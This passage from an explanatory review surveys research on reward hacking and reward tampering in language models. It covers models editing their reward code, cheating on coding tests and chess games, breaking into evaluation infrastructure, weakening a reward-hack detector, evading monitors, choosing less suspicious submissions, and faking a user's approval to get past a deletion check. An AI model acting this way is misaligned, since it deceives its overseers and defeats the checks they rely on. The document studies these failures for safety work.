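- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but its reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade counted.

In the control condition, Llama's reward and accuracy on summaries were both about 0.20. When its own grades set its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) reached about 0.92, and was still about 0.55 in the honest condition.

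So more than half of the inflation on summaries appeared without any incentive to inflate. Taking a model's grade out of its reward removes that incentive, but it doesn't make the model grade its own work reliably, and nothing in the honest condition rewarded accurate grades. Some of the 0.55 may also come from measuring quality with ROUGE. Even a good summary rarely scores near 1 on ROUGE, because there are many ways to word it, so a model that gives a decent summary 0.7 will look badly overconfident. But the use of ROUGE doesn't explain why accuracy was so much lower than in the control condition.

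The other two tasks have clear right answers, and in the honest condition the models barely inflated their grades on them, or even graded themselves slightly too low. When the grade was the reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat faking and real work as two sources of reward that add up. That doesn't fit their set-up, in which a right answer earned nothing extra. More likely, training didn't affect a skill that the model already had.

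### From flattery to the reward code

Language models often rate their own work highly, so training had many high grades to reinforce. Editing the program that computes the reward is rarer, and a model might never try it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on milder kinds of gaming would lead it to edit that program.

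The researchers built a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant gaming. The model first earned reward for echoing users' political views, and then for flattery. Later it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the final task, which the researchers used only for testing and not for training, it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

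After the full series, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those it also altered tests that would have revealed the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers then retrained the model not to game the early tasks. It edited its reward less often afterwards but didn't stop. Adding harmlessness training to the series didn't prevent the edits either.

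The rate of one in 730 is low and took an artificial series of tasks to produce, but it was measured before any training on the final task. At that rate, a run with 256 attempts per training step would produce the edit about once every three steps and reinforce it each time. The result therefore bears mainly on whether a trained model finds tampering. It doesn't show that the model was seeking reward, since the model may just have learned a general habit of exploiting whatever was in reach.

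### When cheating spreads

A year later, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic version in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They trained a model in coding environments where cheating was possible, chosen from those Anthropic had used for its own models. The model was told about several ways to make the tests report success, either in a prompt or through synthetic documents added to its earlier training. It then learned to use these methods during reinforcement learning.

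Once the model began to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways when tested, although training had never rewarded this. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be well behaved so that its developers wouldn't change it. In one test it worked on the code of a safety research project, and in 12% of attempts it tried to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

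After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three countermeasures worked: preventing the model from cheating at all, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the hack is allowed. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable.

The usual explanation for inoculation is that models learn from text in which cheating tends to go with bad character. If a model cheats against its instructions and earns reward for it, training may strengthen the bad character along with the cheating. A model that cheats with permission isn't defying anyone, so there is less bad character to strengthen. Inoculation limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward, so the model still learns to cheat.

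In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the spread and the cure on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct solution would fail, and included hints in the prompt about how to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten measures, eight of them from conversations run by an automated auditor. The other two came from a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague for misconduct.

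Models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time, and their misalignment rose as they learned. Misalignment did not rise in models that never learned to cheat. In other runs, an inoculation prompt stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

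Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether a model could get this protection in advance, so that developers might not have to control every later training prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. Afterwards, its answers were favorable to reward hacking, even when questioners pushed back, and more lenient about its own cheating.

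After the model that had seen the documents learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen them. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone made it do worse on the blackmail test. Without that test, the gap was smaller but remained.

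A further experiment suggests why the documents failed. Jose and Stastny wrote another set, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. So documents could create a new link, but in the amounts tested they couldn't undo the older link between cheating and bad character. The experiment covered only one model and one set of tasks. Still, it is a reason not to judge a model by its statements about hacking, since this model's statements gave no hint of how it would turn out.

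Learning to cheat doesn't always lead a model to misbehave in other ways, and inoculation doesn't always help. Two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, have learned to cheat in many kinds of coding task with almost no rise in other misconduct. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it used. Nobody has yet established which features of a model or its training explain these differences.

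Inoculation may also leave misconduct that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such misconduct by making test questions resemble the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and code with undisclosed security holes. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code.

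Inoculation had a similar weakness. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved again when given the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt with a similar form, or even a prompt that said the opposite. These models learned from written examples, whereas the models at Anthropic learned from their own attempts, which included reasoning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when Dubiński and colleagues used examples the model had written itself or added reasoning. A developer who relies on inoculation should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble its training tasks.

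### Whose wishes the model follows

To find out whether a model is trying to please its grader, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what it believes about that grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f in code while users prefer its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

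grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f).

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both preferences, negative for one that follows its users, and positive for one that follows the grader. The researchers began with matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law. The documents described only each party's preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

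A simpler test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes works. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. But capable models may disbelieve such a statement, or recognise it as a test and give the answer they think the testers want.

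To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS 120B, each to please a different known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three harder sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training was too weak to reverse this. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the sign of a small gap isn't reliable, so changes in the gap are safer evidence.

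They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often sided with the grader over the user, the leadership or the law. The gaps between those three changed much less. This counts against the idea that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened all the gaps.

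The most telling experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one party wanting the task finished at any cost and the other wanting honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

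| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after seeing documents that said the grader rewards finishing, so those documents seem to have added little to what it already assumed. Documents that said the opposite made it keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports.

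Training a model to cheat also widened the gap. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two models on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. On a choice between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that GPT-OSS 120B took to cheating more strongly. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned more than those tricks.

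These results bear on the dispute over whether models aim at reward. A habit that makes no reference to the grader wouldn't change because the model has new beliefs about the grader, so the late version of o3 was using such beliefs to choose its actions, at least in these tests. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for some further purpose, such as keeping its developers from modifying it, and their test can't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. A model that wants approval for its own sake would presumably keep trying to please graders, while one that wants to avoid modification would have no reason to do so once nobody could modify it.

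The evidence on o3 also comes from a single training run, versions without safety training, and mostly short tasks. The documents may do more than change the model's beliefs, as the blackmail test in Jose and Stastny suggests. This matters less for the comparison between early and late versions, because both received the same documents, so a side effect would have to grow during training to produce the result.

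Failing to find reward-seeking is harder to interpret than finding it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the documents used to implant beliefs needed a lot of adjustment before they worked reliably, and that models sometimes failed to use an implanted fact that they could state when asked. When a model shows no effect, as Olmo 3 did in vigji's separate test, the model may not seek reward, or it may never have absorbed the new beliefs.

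### Two fixes during training

If models learn to cheat because training rewards cheating, developers can try to change what each training step reinforces. They then need a way to tell good updates from bad ones without a perfect reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, look for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, let training change the model only in directions it took while learning from clean data.

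Wu and Tang gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, programming problems and the ability to rewrite the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The prompt never suggested cheating, but both models tried to cheat from the first training steps. These attempts failed because the models' own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. The models then tried to solve the problems legitimately for a while, but the problems were so hard that this earned little reward. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that any code would pass.

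The models seem to have returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest work. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating. Both models returned to cheating sooner when the experimenters limited how many correct answers could count at each step.

To detect cheating from the inside, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, the first speaker plans to raise a score by closing customer complaints without fixing anything, and the second plans to fix the underlying problem. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction d. If h is the model's activity on an attempt, the attempt's shortcut score is h · d. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which this score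 exceeds the average for its group of attempts. The more successful of two versions then sets

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z)) if z is above 0,

and leaves the reward alone otherwise. Here σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength.

At the chosen strength of α = 2, what the paper describes as a discount can make the reward for a hack negative. For example, a successful hack worth 3.5 points with z = 1 (σ(z) ≈ 0.73) earns −1.6 at α = 2. At α = 1 it still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails the tests. This probably explains why the rate of cheating in Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and hardly changed at higher values.

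The table shows how often each model cheated after training, when it could still rewrite the tests, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini cheats | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama cheats | Llama solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to cheat | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Chance to cheat, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
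| Penalty subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward scaled by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it writes was the least effective method against cheating. Wu and Tang argue that the model can learn during training to cheat without using the blocked direction, whereas changing the reward makes cheating less worthwhile. The judge was another language model that only had to decide whether an attempt seemed to exploit the evaluator. It came close to the best result without access to the model's internals.

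The scaled reward can miss cheating because the score z is relative. If every attempt in a group cheats, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. Training could also favour cheating that doesn't register as a shortcut, much as the agent in the simulated room learned to evade its tampering detector. The researchers found that the shortcut direction stays almost the same during training, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty, where evading detection earned no extra reward.

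Deng and colleagues track the direction in which training changes a model, rather than looking for cheating directly. They assume this direction stays fairly steady as long as the model learns honestly. They compared the main direction of change at step 20 with the one at step 80, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was around 0.8 in an honest run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to cheat, with some layers falling below 0.1.

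Their method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records how its weights change. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this change into separate directions and ranks them by size. The method keeps the K largest as the columns of a matrix U. In later reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G, the change that training would have made, with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G,

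where Λ gives more weight to the larger directions. Whatever part of the gradient lies outside the trusted directions disappears.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary training, the observed reward climbed to about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, which they measured on problems without the loophole, was 0.19 after one pass through the data and zero after two. With the restriction, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes, whether K was 1, 5 or 10. With two existing methods for stabilising training, it ended at zero, as it did under ordinary training.

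The restriction delays cheating but may not prevent it. With one trusted direction, the model hadn't fully exploited the loophole after 400 steps. With five or ten, Deng and colleagues report that it didn't cheat until step 200. Part of the delay might come from slower learning overall, since the method discards much of each update, and the paper includes no comparison with ordinary training at a lower learning rate. But honest performance peaked at least as high as in ordinary training, so the restriction can't have blocked all useful learning. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

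Unlike the other method, Wu and Tang's needs no trusted programming examples, only sentences that separate shortcuts from honest effort. But they have to assume that the model represents an unfamiliar trick the same way as the shortcuts in those sentences. They also chose the shortcut direction over directions for deception and for awareness of being tested because it best tracked cheating they could already identify, and they set α by its effect on that same cheating. A developer facing an unknown trick couldn't make either choice that way.

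Deng and colleagues need trusted examples of the task but no description of cheating. They also assume that honest learning will keep to the directions it took early on, and that cheating lies mostly outside them. The first assumption becomes less likely to hold as a run gets longer and the model has to learn things that the clean examples didn't cover. On tasks that people can't check, developers may have no trusted examples, though they could still write the pairs of sentences.

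## Reports of tampering in frontier systems

In most of the experiments on language models, researchers planted the loophole or told the model how to cheat. Even Anthropic's study of its own production environments began with a model that had learned the tricks from a prompt or from documents. But developers and outside testers have also found faked results that nobody set up, in simple robots and in frontier models, the most capable systems of their day.

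### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known early case comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward function on people's choices between short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. A person made these choices in less than an hour, while the agent built up about 70 hours of experience, so the learned function judged nearly everything the agent did.

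Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that, in another task, held its hand in front of the object instead of grasping it, which looked like a grip in the camera's image. The camera worked, and the evaluators could have been entirely honest. But a flat image can look the same whether the hand is around the object or in front of it, so the image is an indistinguishable proxy signal. This is input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the hand's position broke the link between image and grasp that the designers relied on. The robot could have hit on the pose by chance, like the agents that found the bucket in the tomato grid.

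The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Like a scale under the diamond, the lines gave the reward function more information.

### When users' approval is the signal

Ratings from the public can mislead in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because several changes went in at once,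 this account does not show how much the clicks contributed.

If a user clicks thumbs-up because the model's praise is pleasant, the click correctly records what the user likes. The designers mistakenly rewarded that click, so the model is gaming the reward. If the praise instead convinces the user that a bad answer is good, the model is tampering, because it has influenced a person who is part of the reward process.

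The GPT-4o episode looks more like gaming than tampering. The new reward signal drew on clicks that ChatGPT's users had already made, so the model probably could not influence those users during training, only after release.

Before the full launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users' response was positive. The reward was based partly on users' approval, and OpenAI had checked it by asking whether users approved. A performance score is useful for checking a reward only if it measures the task in some other way.

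### Software tasks with an automatic scorer

An agent scored by a program may be able to tamper with that program. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, described many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave models programming and AI research tasks, then found the cheating by reading runs with implausibly high scores and by having another language model search the transcripts.

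METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. Part of this difference may be because RE-Bench lets the model see the code that computes its score. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR also found cases of cheating by OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These runs were tests rather than training, so the model received no reward, and the score takes the place of the observed reward. Some of METR's cases are tampering and others are gaming. When o3 had to make a program faster, it sometimes interfered with how the scorer measured time, which is tampering. It also submitted a correct answer that the scorer had already computed, which is gaming because the scorer accurately marked the answer as correct.

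After o3 cheated, METR asked it ten times whether it had acted as the user intended, and it answered no every time. So o3 could tell what the user wanted, whereas some of the models on the text grids may not have known their task. Its answers don't explain why it cheated, because a model can recognise cheating in a transcript whatever caused it.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models overwrote the stored position with one in which the engine was losing. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%, without any hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

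This case is harder to classify. If the stored position is a record of the moves both sides have played, the model has falsified the record, which is input tampering. If the stored position is the game itself, the model has a winning position and got it by exploiting an instruction to win that didn't mention legal moves, which is gaming. The second reading matches the study's title. The models had almost no chance of winning honestly, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would cheat in a game they could win.

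### The newest models under test

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Research & Development World gives the three results:

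| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The middle estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

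Cheating seems to be a particular problem on long tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an online summary of the report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article in The Decoder, describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into simulated systems and find hidden strings called flags. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. One model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. AISI found no clear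 relationship between capability and cheating.

A flag is another proxy that cannot tell the goal from an imitation, because the string is the same whether the model solved the problem as intended or took the flag from somewhere else. Taking the flag is gaming if the flag checker still works as built. Breaking into the evaluation infrastructure would become tampering if the model changed the checker or its records.

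According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models said their cheating was wrong less than half the time when testers asked about it afterwards. The rate for o3 was ten out of ten, but the tasks and questions differed, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models have become less candid. It does suggest that asking a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it cheated.

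OpenAI built a test around the same weakness. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and hid a second flag in the infrastructure around each one. Getting this flag was hard, but easier than solving the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

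OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training but says it didn't build training tasks to match this test. The result is therefore some evidence that restraint carried over to a new situation, though narrow evidence, because the test had only two kinds of planted target. When AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. These attacks weren't reward tampering, but they show that Astra didn't always stay within its task.

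### Cheating that earned reward in training

To find out whether cheating is being reinforced, developers have to examine training itself, since tests show only what the finished model does. Anthropic published figures on this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Another Claude model read samples from every training step and flagged episodes in which the model in training looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials. It also judged whether each attempt had earned reward.

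On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common: on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, the judge flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Most attempts therefore earned nothing, and the low rate of rewarded cheating is due in large part to environments that were hard to cheat in. Even at 0.06%, training would reinforce cheating 600 times in a hypothetical run of a million episodes. The rate stayed roughly stable during training, so this reinforcement didn't visibly compound.

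Taking an answer from outside the task is usually gaming. Anthropic also looked for episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. This is input tampering if the grader relies on the report to judge the work. On shared environments, the rate of these episodes fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, though some models in between had slightly lower rates than Mythos 5.1.

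Reward hacking was much worse in computer-use environments, where a model works through a graphical screen. Some tasks had a login page but gave the model no password, and training rewarded it for guessing one. This behavior spread to other environments. In a test that reproduced the situation, every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks of its environment in about 20% of runs. Guessing a password to reach the task is gaming, because it leaves the reward process intact. But Anthropic also saw models search for answer files and tamper with the infrastructure of the container, the closed-off computer where the task runs. On new computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 showed some form of reward hacking about 15% of the time.

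Around half of Anthropic's computer-use environments either encouraged hacking or had weaknesses a model could reach. The company removed these environments from future runs until it could improve them. It had tested new environments for hacks before using them, but the older models it used for testing couldn't find some of the hacks. It also hadn't gone back to the oldest environments after its tests improved. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these hacks when given much more computing time and better prompts.

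Clear cases of a model changing its own score are rarer in these documents. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, mentions two cases in which the model hacked the scoring system to give itself perfect scores. They were among 20 transcripts that Anthropic selected from 1,000 for manual review. In four others, the model found a way to cheat but declined on ethical grounds. In one, it chose a lower-scoring but still unfair submission to look less suspicious. A monitor that checks only for implausibly high scores would probably miss that submission.

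An incident from Fable 5.1's use inside Anthropic resembles input tampering, though no reward was involved. A check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something. The model got past this check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic's monitoring found such workarounds to restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

### Newer models and lower rates

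Most of the comparisons between a model and its predecessor show less cheating in the newer model. *Reward Hacking*, from the same summary as the two altered scores, gives cheating rates for tasks that had no honest solution.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
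| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Attacks on a planted flag | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The tests differ too much to compare rates across rows. The decline also isn't steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating only about ten weeks before OpenAI released Astra. This and AISI's finding that cheating doesn't follow capability suggest that a developer's training choices matter more than the model's capability.

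OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work with both models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. Astra also received fewer of the milder flags for reward hacking, but it searched for credentials more often than Sol did. The replay is probably better evidence about everyday use than the planted flags, because the tasks were real, although another model simulated the results of each action.

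### What the searches can miss

These figures include only the cheating that was detected. Fakes that pass the scorer have to be found another way, so testers rely on suspicious scores, a second model's judgement or people reading transcripts. Each method catches some kinds of cheating better than others. For example, Anthropic's judge checked for answers from outside the task, so its rate for successful cheating may leave out cases where a model weakened a test using only the files it had. Anthropic says that even its classifiers often can't clearly determine whether an action in a computer-use task is a hack.

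A fall in detected cheating can also mean that the cheating has become harder to see. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Astra also wrote more often that it might be in a test (9.6% of the replayed tasks, versus 2.8% for Sol). When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model wrote this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, saw such remarks in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

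Models often reason about graders without cheating. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, most of the long coding episodes included reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but Anthropic thinks that most of these episodes didn't involve exploiting a grader. Such reasoning shows that the model has an idea of how its work will earn reward, but not that it wants the reward. The experiment on o3 therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader instead of counting how often it mentioned one.

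Outsiders can't easily work out why the rates differ, because developers keep most of their training tasks and rewards private. Anthropic cautions that each of its models trained on a different mix of environments, so part of any difference may come from the environments. Outside evaluators see more, but under conditions the developer sets. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve what METR published.
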